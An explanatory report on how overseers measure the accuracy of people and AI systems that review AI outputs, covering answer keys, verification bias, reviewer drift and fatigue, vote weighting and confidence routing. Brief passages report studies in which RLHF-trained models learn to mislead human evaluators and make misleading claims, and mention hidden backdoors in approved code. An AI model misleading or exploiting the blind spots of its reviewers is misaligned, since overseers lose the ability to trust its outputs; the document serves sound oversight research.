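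The 27 images are also a small and lopsided set, with 21 positives and 6 negatives. Someone who called every image positive would be right 77.8% of the time, almost as often as the students were without AI. Balanced accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight, rose from 76.4% to 81.0% with AI. But nearly all the increase came from the six negative images, where the program was always right. Six images are too few to show how much the program would help with healthy knees in general.

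It is also uncertain whether the panel's key was better than the repository's. Before the three readers met, their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the split into negative and positive, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their grades were also more severe on average than the repository's, and images with identical sets of individual grades sometimes received different final grades. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusions were unstable across two expert keys.

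Judgments about individual students also changed with the answer key. More extraverted students appeared less accurate under the repository's labels but not under the panel's key. The students accepted a wrong diagnosis from the program in 15.6% of cases under the repository's labels and 7.8% under the panel's key. An overseer who used such results to choose or train reviewers would make different decisions depending on the key.

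### Work on which experts disagree

The radiologists could give a doubtful image its own grade, but people who review AI agents often have to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent followed a policy that leaves room for interpretation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied agents in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Im and a coworker independently judged 120 conversations on whether the agent handled the request correctly, complied with the company's policy, and made the right decision about changing the customer's data.

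The two reviewers agreed about the request in 84% of conversations, about the data in 75% and about the policy in only 65%. They then met and decided to judge policy compliance only by the final result, ignoring any missteps the agent had corrected. After they judged all the conversations again, agreement on the policy rose to 74%. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at about 0.31, because both reviewers now answered "compliant" more often and so were more likely to agree by chance.

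If the two annotators were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 65% agreement would mean each was about 77% accurate. A perfect reviewer would then score about 77% when graded against either annotator's labels. The disagreement may also come from different but reasonable readings of the policy, in which case no single accuracy figure describes either annotator.

Im and the coworker settled their remaining disagreements, which affected 62 of the 120 conversations, and used the final verdicts to score four automatic evaluators. On policy compliance, the evaluators matched those verdicts an estimated 60% to 67% of the time, while answering "compliant" every time would have matched 69%. Im repeated the analysis using only the verdicts the two had agreed on from the start. The main findings about requests and data changes held, but the evaluators' ranking on policy compliance changed,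 so Im does not claim that any one was best at judging it.

The benchmark also has its own key, which specifies the correct final state of the customer database and any required actions. In about 82% of conversations, this key matched the final human verdict on whether the agent handled the request correctly. A person who agreed completely with Im's standard would therefore lose about 18 points if scored against the benchmark's key.

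Even unanimous experts may be wrong about some work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers plans to have AI agents research how to make more advanced AI safe. Someone would have to judge, for example, how much an experiment on a small model reveals about whether a more capable one would secretly pursue its own goals. The paper calls such tasks "fuzzy", meaning they lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about them. It argues that human judgment is systematically flawed on the hardest of these tasks.

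Its historical example is the aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. A panel of those physicists would probably have produced a unanimous but wrong answer key. Experiments eventually corrected the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't safely wait for such corrections when a mistaken judgment could lead them to deploy a dangerous AI. They add that training agents to win human approval leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to notice. If the people who write the key overlook the same errors as the reviewers, the test can't show that the reviewers missed them.

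The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often experts misjudge such research. It suggests taking test cases from tasks that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts, who can supply the key, or from completed research whose results the AI being tested has never seen. Human reviewers would also have to be unfamiliar with those results when they are the ones being tested. Both tests would show how reviewers perform when somebody knows the answer, but reviewers may perform differently when nobody does.

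### What it costs to improve the key

Adjudication, in which people discuss disputed items and agree on a verdict, can correct careless mistakes and expose vague instructions. But it takes time from the most qualified people, and more than half of the conversations in Im's study needed it. The discussion may also produce agreement without making the verdicts more accurate, for example if a junior expert defers to a senior one.

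Rechecking only the disagreements with the answer key can never lower a score, so the overseer should also recheck a random sample of the agreements. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of 46 cases in which the best language models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, disagreed with the human labels for arguments about the minimum wage. Many of the supposed model errors were errors in the labels. Correcting them would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the paper calls that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the cases where the models and the labels agreed.

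That sample has to be fairly large. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 2.1% of its AI-written labels for online shopping data are wrong, and attributes all the errors to items with mixed agreement. An audit of 100 unanimous labels found no errors, but by the rule of three, up to about 3% of the unanimous labels could still be wrong, which is more than the 2.1% estimated for the whole set.

Collecting several labels per item is simpler. If three people are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. But this takes three verdicts per item instead of one, and reviewers often make the same mistakes. If everyone gets the same 5% of items wrong and the three people are still 90% accurate overall, their majority verdict is right only 94% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise that above 95%.

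Another option is to model disagreement explicitly, but this requires more data. Chew and colleagues tried their check for a single shared truth on a dataset in which four people labelled 500 items. The labellers said whether one statement followed from another and explained why. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense.

If the items explain most of the variation in these judgments, it is reasonable to assume that each item has a single correct answer. If some judges are consistently stricter, or certain pairs of people consistently accept each other's reasoning, it is better to assume that each person has a separate standard. Chew and colleagues found substantial variation from all three sources and concluded that separate standards fit the task better. Their analysis needed 7,710 judgments for about 1,900 labels, and it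 included only four people, which is very few for estimating how much people differ. They also acknowledge that two people may agree with each other because they share a bad habit.

An overseer who can't settle on one key can make several. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, recommend this for machine learning in general, because every key depends on choices that someone could have made differently. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, whose creators put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones. Högberg and colleagues accept that extra keys take time and money, but argue that overestimating a system's performance can cost more.

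An overseer scoring reviewers may only need to make a second key for the disputed items and see whether the ranking changes. If the same reviewer comes first with both keys, the overseer can choose that reviewer without resolving the dispute. Leaving out the disputed items takes less work, but like choosing only items with certain answers, it doesn't test how reviewers handle difficult cases.

### Checking only what the reviewer rejected

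Even a perfect key gives misleading results if the overseer applies it to the wrong cases. Companies usually investigate the outputs that a reviewer rejects, because a rejection has consequences, and leave the approved ones alone. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed, with these results:

| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Approved | 30 | 945 |

Of the 25 rejections audited, 20 (80%) were correct. But the reviewer caught only 20 of the 50 flaws, a hit rate of 40%. If the reviewer had missed 300 flaws instead of 30, the audit would have given the same result.

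In medicine, this is called verification bias. It arises when doctors are more likely to order the definitive test for patients whose first test was positive, which makes the first test seem better at detecting disease than it is. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

The same thing has happened in studies of human judgment. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* examines three studies of how well police officers recognise people under the influence of drugs. In two of them, researchers ran toxicology tests only on people the officers had judged impaired. If an officer failed to recognise someone who had taken drugs, no test result could reveal the mistake.

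### Auditing a random sample of approvals

The overseer can fix this by also checking a random sample of approvals. In the example, a sample of 100 would contain about three flawed outputs. If the audit finds three, the overseer can estimate that about 29 of the 975 approvals are flawed, so the hit rate is about 20 out of 49, or 41%.

This estimate is rough because it depends on only three flawed approvals. The exact 95% interval for three flaws in 100 approvals corresponds to a hit rate between about 19% and 77%. Checking 300 approvals and finding nine flaws would narrow the range to about 27% to 60%. There is also about a 4% chance that a sample of 100 contains no flaws, which would make the reviewer look perfect.

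Statistical corrections have the same difficulty. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. If we count only the people who had a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

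But the 40 people represent 400, so the 5 cancers represent about 50. Scaling up both groups this way puts the scan's hit rate at only 57%. One fewer cancer among the 40 would raise the result to 63%, and one more would lower it to 53%. The paper's full title adds that such corrections are inadequate "when there are few false negatives". The scaling also assumes that the 40 people are typical of everyone with a normal scan, but they may have had a biopsy because of other symptoms. To avoid the same problem, an overseer should select which approvals to check at random.

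If an AI monitor can identify riskier approvals, the overseer can check more of those, as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose the 100 riskiest approvals contain 20 of the 30 missed flaws. The overseer checks all 100 and a random 100 of the other 875, and finds about 21 flaws. If the overseer treated these 200 as a simple random sample of all 975 approvals, they would estimate about 102 missed flaws. Counting each flaw from the first group once and each flaw from the second group 8.75 times (875 / 100) corrects this and gives about 30 on average. This estimate is somewhat more precise than one from 200 approvals chosen at random.

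The audit of approvals must also be as thorough as the investigation of rejections. If a quick audit finds only half of the flaws the reviewer in the example missed, the reviewer's hit rate will appear to be 57% instead of 40%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans with similarly uneven checks. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test for a blood clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. The equivalent in AI review would be to count approved code as sound because nothing has gone wrong yet, although a hidden backdoor may cause no trouble until someone uses it.

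## When a reviewer's skill changes after the test

Even with a sound answer key and a random sample of cases, a score measures the reviewer's skill only at the time of the test. Afterwards, the reviewer may tire, learn the job or receive more cases per hour. The overseer may introduce a new tool, or the developer may update the AI, which then makes different mistakes. Researchers call the resulting change in performance drift.

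### How much people drift

Mou and colleagues, whose deferral system tracks changes in reviewers' skill, cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Without the hit rates for the same periods, it is unclear whether they became worse at telling healthy cases from diseased ones or just readier to report a problem.

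Large changes in accuracy were rare among the online workers who labelled the CIFAR-10H photographs. Each of the 2,571 workers labelled 200 photographs, and only 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on the second hundred than on the first. If every worker had been steadily 95% accurate, we would expect about one such drop by chance, and weaker workers would add a few more. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse, while another fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. But a day spent reading agent transcripts may tire people more than labelling 200 easy photographs.

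### Deferring to a reviewer who changes

In learning to defer, R is the reviewer's chance of being right on a case. Mou and colleagues let R depend on the reviewer's position in a sequence of cases as well as on the case itself. The AI's answers don't depend on position, so only the decision to defer changes with it. Letting R vary with position helps only if the reviewer's accuracy is sometimes above the AI's and sometimes below it.

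The program has two versions. One has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence. The other uses a recurrent network, which updates a running summary with every case. The network's inputs are the case itself and whether the reviewer was right on the last deferred case. When the AI handles a case, there is no new reviewer result, so the program reuses the last one.

The table compares the recurrent version with a system that ignores drift. All the reviewers were simulated. Their accuracy followed the curves of three of the 18 workers for the photographs and invented curves for the hate-speech task.

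| Task | Change in the reviewer | Ignoring drift | Following drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Collapse late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Short lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Decline in the second half | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

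Across both versions, ignoring drift lost between 0.9 and 3.5 points on the photographs. These workers were among the most changeable of the 2,571, so the loss would be smaller for a typical reviewer. A third test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the working week. Tracking drift helped there too, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the variation because realistic variation was too small to change any deferral decisions.

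Training and testing also used the same curve of each reviewer's accuracy, so the systems could learn in advance when that reviewer would get worse. The recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points when it received no feedback about the reviewer. Replaying the three workers' real answers gave similar gains, but the curves came from those same answers. An overseer would have, at best, the curve from an earlier day. When one simulated worker unexpectedly became 10 points less accurate after the fiftieth case, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse on the next ten cases than the system that ignored drift.

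Feedback is more useful when the reviewer departs from the usual pattern, but a program that has stopped deferring to a reviewer gets no feedback on them and can't detect whether their skill has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring a few cases to that reviewer to check.

### How many recent items to count

A simpler approach is to score the reviewer only on recent known-answer items. Suppose the overseer counts the last w items, while the reviewer's accuracy p changes steadily by s per item. The results in the window are on average about w/2 items old, so the estimate lags behind the true accuracy by about s × w/2. Luck adds a variance of p(1 − p)/w. The expected squared error is therefore about

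p(1 − p)/w + (s × w/2)²

and it is smallest when

w = (2p(1 − p)/s²)^(1/3)

The best window is 68 items for a reviewer who is about 80% accurate and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy over 100 known-answer items. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Items counted | Error from luck | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
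| 40 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 68 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

For a reviewer who declines this slowly, any window from 40 to 100 items works about equally well. If the loss of 10 points instead happens over 100 ordinary cases, and only one case in ten has a known answer, the best window is about 15 known-answer items, which span 150 cases. The typical error is then about 13 points, larger than the decline the overseer is trying to detect.

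Gradually giving old results less weight doesn't avoid the trade-off between noise and lag. A rule that moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result is as noisy as a 19-item window and lags just as much.

Mou and colleagues drew their workers' accuracy curves using windows of 20 photographs. For someone who is steadily 95% accurate, accuracy measured over 20 photographs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so some of the smaller bumps in the curves may be luck. The simulated reviewers repeated those bumps in every sequence.

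An overseer who mainly fears a sudden collapse in accuracy can set an alarm instead. Suppose a reviewer is normally 90% accurate, and the overseer investigates whenever the reviewer gets 14 or fewer right in a batch of 20. This will catch a fall to 60% accuracy about 87% of the time, but a fall to 80% only about 20% of the time. A reviewer whose accuracy hasn't changed will set off the alarm in about 1% of batches.

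### How more review can let more harm through

The overseer can cause drift by sending a reviewer too many cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this for a coding agent whose riskier actions need a person's approval. The dataset contains 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, such as disguised commands to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A program using fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

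reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches its capacity, C. Its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
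| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every case to the reviewer lets more harm through because routine cases use up attention, leaving less for dangerous ones that come later. Suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 80% and ten dangerous actions are still to come before it reaches its minimum. One extra case lowers the chance of catching each of them by 2 points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer on average. Under this model, the extra case is worth sending only if it has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous.

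Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people. Fatigue is well documented, but nobody has shown that it follows this formula when people approve agents' actions. If the decline is slower, it could be safest to send the reviewer everything. The result also depends on the order of the cases. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, any extra low-risk cases would come last and wouldn't make the earlier decisions worse. This is often impossible when agents are waiting for approval in real time.

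### People supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested real people, although not under a heavy workload. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks, and one failed the checks visibly, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they saw their results after the first round.

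They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Even so, Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks optimistic for silent defects.

Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make additional checks (about 92% and 91%), but they recognised the defect more often (31% and 54%). An overseer who had scored them in the first round would have underestimated them in the second. The reason for the improvement is less certain, because the feedback had also told them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant reported suspecting a trap. The experiment had no group without feedback and did not measure how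 often people doubted correct code.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the second order, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer's hit rate could depend on what the agent did a few minutes earlier, and known-answer items placed just after obvious failures would overstate that rate.

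Confidence ratings were not a useful sign of missed defects. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed. Time was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, but a drop in a reviewer's usual time per case is easy to measure, and an overseer could still treat it as a reason to test them again.

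### What reviewers expect from the AI

A reviewer who has seen an AI succeed many times may start to check it less. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, one person described doing exactly this. Signal detection theory shows how much such an expectation could matter even if the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same. If a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that minimises mistakes is

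c = ln((1 − b)/b) / d′

where b is the share of outputs the reviewer believes to be flawed. With a d′ of 2 and a belief that 25% are flawed, the best criterion gives a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. If the belief falls to 5%, the best criterion gives a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. An overseer could restore the original criterion by telling the reviewer to treat a missed flaw as about six times as bad as a false alarm.

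Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who expected the AI to be right. They told 192 participants that a language model was correct most of the time but not always, and had each of them answer four questions with its help. Each question had two possible answers and was about law, medicine or Lojban, an artificial language. The model's answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the model, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

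Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a hit rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. The 38% overstates their ability to catch the model's errors, because in 20 of those 72 cases the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions with access to GPT-4's answers, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half of them received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so a new tool doesn't necessarily make reviewers better.

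Recchia and colleagues told all participants the same thing about the AI's reliability, so the studies can't show how much that belief contributed to participants accepting wrong answers. They may have accepted them simply because the questions were hard. The studies also used models that are now old.

Researchers later re-examined experiments by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with an AI did better than either alone. Part of that success probably came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers on the rest. This works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so the team can lose its advantage as the AI improves, even if the people's skill stays the same.

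### When the AI's outputs change

Training can also change how convincing an AI's mistakes are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people only a few minutes to check each answer. They reported that the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% in question answering and 18.3% in programming after the AI was trained on human feedback.

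Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each story. In 86% to 88% of cases, that beginning didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved accuracy in the original experiment.

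They repeated only one of the experiments, and without human evaluators, so the original finding about people remains untested under better conditions. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for this. After such training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace test the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading. The high ratings don't show that a careful reviewer would have missed these problems.

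A change in presentation alone can affect AI overseers. In the restaurant test by Chen and colleagues, which used language models as reviewers, the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no account of how they had been checked, and 96% when they came with the most elaborate account. The two Anthropic models in the test barely changed. An organisation that uses one AI to check another should therefore retest the checker when the other AI starts giving longer explanations.

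An update can also lower a reviewer's hit rate by removing the easy flaws. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of obvious flaws and 40% of subtle ones, and an AI produces 60 obvious and 40 subtle flaws per 1,000 outputs. The hit rate is 73%. If an update leaves only 6 obvious and 30 subtle flaws, the hit rate falls to 49%, even though the reviewer misses fewer flaws, about 18 instead of 27.

The overseer can find out whether the reviewer or the AI has changed by saving some flawed outputs from the AI's old version and mixing them with flawed outputs from the new one. If the reviewer still catches the old flaws as often but misses more of the new ones, the flaws have become harder to find. If the reviewer misses more of both, the reviewer has probably changed. With 30 flaws of each kind, each hit rate has a standard error of about 8 or 9 points, so the comparison will detect only large changes.

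## What a wrong estimate does to oversight

An overseer uses estimates of reviewers' skill to decide whose verdict should count when reviewers disagree, to judge how accurate an AI system is, and to choose which cases a person should see. Some large errors in these estimates have no effect, but some small ones shift the result by several percentage points.

### Weighting the verdicts of several reviewers

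When several reviewers judge the same output, the overseer can give more weight to the better ones. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula for three reviewers, including independent mistakes, the best weight for a reviewer with accuracy p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The overseer adds up the weights on each side and accepts the verdict with the larger total. The rule comes from multiplying probabilities, as in the Dawid–Skene model. A rejection by a reviewer who is 80% accurate multiplies the odds that the output is flawed by four, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved in 1982 that it is optimal when the overseer knows every reviewer's accuracy, but in practice the overseer has only estimates.

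Suppose three reviewers are each 80% accurate. With equal weights, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the overseer believes that one of them is 99% accurate, that reviewer gets a weight of 4.60, while the other two have a combined weight of 2.77. The overrated reviewer then outvotes the other two whenever they disagree, so the group's accuracy falls to 80%, and 20 verdicts in a hundred are wrong instead of the one the overseer expects.

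The table shows what happens with other estimates of the same reviewer, when the estimates of the other two are correct.

| Estimated accuracy of the third reviewer | Weight | Group's real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 70.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 80.0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 89.6% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 89.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 89.6% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 80.0% |

Any estimate between 50% and about 94% leads to the same decisions, because the third reviewer then matters only when the other two disagree. At exactly 50%, the overseer ignores the reviewer and has to toss a coin when the others disagree. Below 50%, the overseer treats each of the reviewer's verdicts as evidence for the opposite one. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (2022) finds more generally that small errors in the estimates don't affect the group's accuracy, and that underestimates usually do less harm than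 overestimates.

Underrating an exceptional reviewer can still do harm. If the third reviewer is 99% accurate and the overseer estimates 80%, the other two can outvote that reviewer. The group is then right 95.7% of the time instead of 99%, so it makes more than four times as many mistakes.

### How shrinkage protects the vote

An overseer can easily estimate a reviewer's accuracy at close to 100%. If three reviewers are each 80% accurate, there is a 29% chance that at least one gets ten out of ten. The formula gives a raw score of 100% an infinite weight, so no number of colleagues could outvote that reviewer.

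With the Beta(8, 2) prior used earlier, shrinkage lowers the estimate for a reviewer who scored ten out of ten to 90%. This gives the reviewer a weight of 2.20, which is too low to override two colleagues with estimates of 80%. But if the two colleagues each scored seven out of ten, their estimates are 75% and their combined weight is also 2.20. A slightly worse score from either colleague would then let the first reviewer override them both.

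The shrunk average is the right number to use in the vote even though the reviewer's true accuracy is uncertain, because the probability that the next verdict is right is the average of the reviewer's possible accuracies, weighted by how likely each one is. According to *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, if the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, the group accuracy the overseer expects will match the real one, however noisy the estimates are. Raw scores don't meet this condition for reviewers with perfect scores, which is where it matters most.

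The drawback of shrinkage is that the overseer takes longer to recognise a real expert. With this prior, a reviewer needs 25 correct verdicts in a row before their estimated accuracy is high enough to override two colleagues at 80%. The chance of getting 25 out of 25 right is 78% for a reviewer who is 99% accurate and 0.4% for one who is 80% accurate.

### Correcting the AI's measured accuracy

Overseers also use reviewers' verdicts to measure the AI's accuracy. If reviewers approve 88.5% of its outputs, the overseer may report that the AI is 88.5% accurate, but the reviewers approved some flawed outputs and rejected some sound ones. Correcting for these errors with a wrong estimate of the reviewers' miss rate or false-alarm rate distorts the AI's measured accuracy, just as a wrong estimate of choice consistency distorts inferred reward gaps.

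Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Let θ be the AI's true accuracy, f the reviewers' false-alarm rate and m their miss rate. They approve a share 1 − f of the sound outputs and a share m of the flawed ones, so the total share approved is

r = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)m

Solving for θ gives

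θ = (r − m) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the AI is 90% accurate and the reviewers have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. Out of 1,000 outputs, they approve 855 sound ones and 30 flawed ones, so the approval rate r is 88.5%. An overseer who knows both error rates can calculate the AI's true accuracy of 90% from r. The table shows the accuracy the overseer would calculate with the correct false-alarm rate but other miss rates.

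| Miss rate the overseer believes | AI accuracy the overseer infers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92.4% |
| 20% | 91.3% |
| 30% (true) | 90.0% |
| 40% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 85.6% |

Overrating the reviewers makes the AI look better than it is. An overseer who believes the miss rate is 10% concludes that 7.6% of outputs are flawed, when 10% actually are. Underrating the reviewers makes the AI look worse, which could lead a developer to delay a release or fix something that works.

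A short test can easily make a reviewer seem more skilled than they are. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 30% will miss at most one of ten seeded flaws about 15% of the time, and the overseer will then record a miss rate of 0% or 10%.

Correcting with a wrong error rate can also be worse than not correcting. The uncorrected figure of 88.5% is only 1.5 points too low, because the 30 flawed outputs the reviewers approved partly offset the 45 sound ones they rejected. The figure corrected using a 10% miss rate is 2.4 points too high.

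### Why a small error in the false-alarm rate matters more

When an AI is usually right, its inferred accuracy depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate, because sound outputs outnumber flawed ones, here by nine to one. If the overseer has the right miss rate of 30% but believes that the false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 5%, the formula gives an AI accuracy of 97.5% instead of 90%. This five-point error has three times the effect of a twenty-point error in the miss rate. If the overseer believes that the false-alarm rate is 15%, the formula gives 106%, an impossible value that at least shows something is wrong.

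This affects how the overseer should test the reviewers. Choi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty in the corrected accuracy when the test has n₁ sound items and n₀ flawed ones:

variance of θ ≈ [variance of r + θ²f(1 − f)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²m(1 − m)/n₀] / (1 − f − m)²

In the example, a test with 50 sound and 10 flawed items, followed by 1,000 real outputs, gives a standard error of about 5.1 percentage points. Splitting the 60 items evenly would raise that to 5.9. An overseer who mainly wants to measure a fairly accurate AI should therefore use more sound items than one who wants to learn a reviewer's hit rate.

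Having the reviewers judge 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000 reduces the standard error only from 5.1 to 4.8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 60-item test of the reviewers, and more verdicts from the same people don't reduce that part. If the overseer knows nothing about the reviewers' error rates, one verdict per output can't establish the AI's accuracy. An AI that is 98% accurate would also get an approval rate of about 88.5% from reviewers who make both kinds of error 10% of the time.

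An overseer with trusted verdicts for 60 outputs may not need the correction. If those outputs are a random sample of the AI's work, the share that are sound directly estimates the AI's accuracy, with a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 5.1 points when a similar number of items is used to test the reviewers. Testing the reviewers makes more sense when the overseer can create flawed items easily or will use the same error rates for many measurements.

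Choi and colleagues found the same problem with AI judges. They had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, and calculated whether estimating a judge's error rates would take fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. It would have taken fewer for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models on a text benchmark, and for none on an image benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. These comparisons assume the best possible mix of correct and incorrect answers for testing each judge, which would be hard to arrange.

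An overseer needs less information to judge only whether a new version of the AI is better. If reviewers' error rates are the same for both versions, the version with more approvals is better, but the difference will look too small. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, an increase in the share of good outputs from 90% to 94% raises the approval rate by only 2.6 points. The comparison fails if the new version's flaws are harder to find.

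### Google DeepMind's test of routing by confidence

In the third kind of decision, the overseer chooses between accepting the AI's verdict and asking a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate. The researchers used high-quality human raters' labels for 1,918 sentences as the answer key.

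One set of verdicts came from an AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and reported its confidence. The other came from people recruited through Prolific, who could research online. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human reviewers' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences, or 15%.

| Source of the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
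|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 75.1% |
| Majority of human reviewers | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence cases sent to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with evidence shown to people | 91.3% |

An overseer who looked only at the first three rows would let the AI decide everything. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The benefit of routing is

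gain = share of cases sent × (reviewers' accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The gain here is 15% of 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The reviewers' accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences doesn't affect the result. An overseer who assumed the reviewers would be right on 80.6% of the difficult cases, as they were overall, would expect a gain of 2.9 points.

The last row comes from a further experiment in which reviewers of low-confidence sentences saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues had compared nine kinds of assistance, and this was the only one that significantly improved individual reviewers' accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When reviewers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Testing a reviewer without assistance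 may therefore give a wrong estimate of their accuracy with it.

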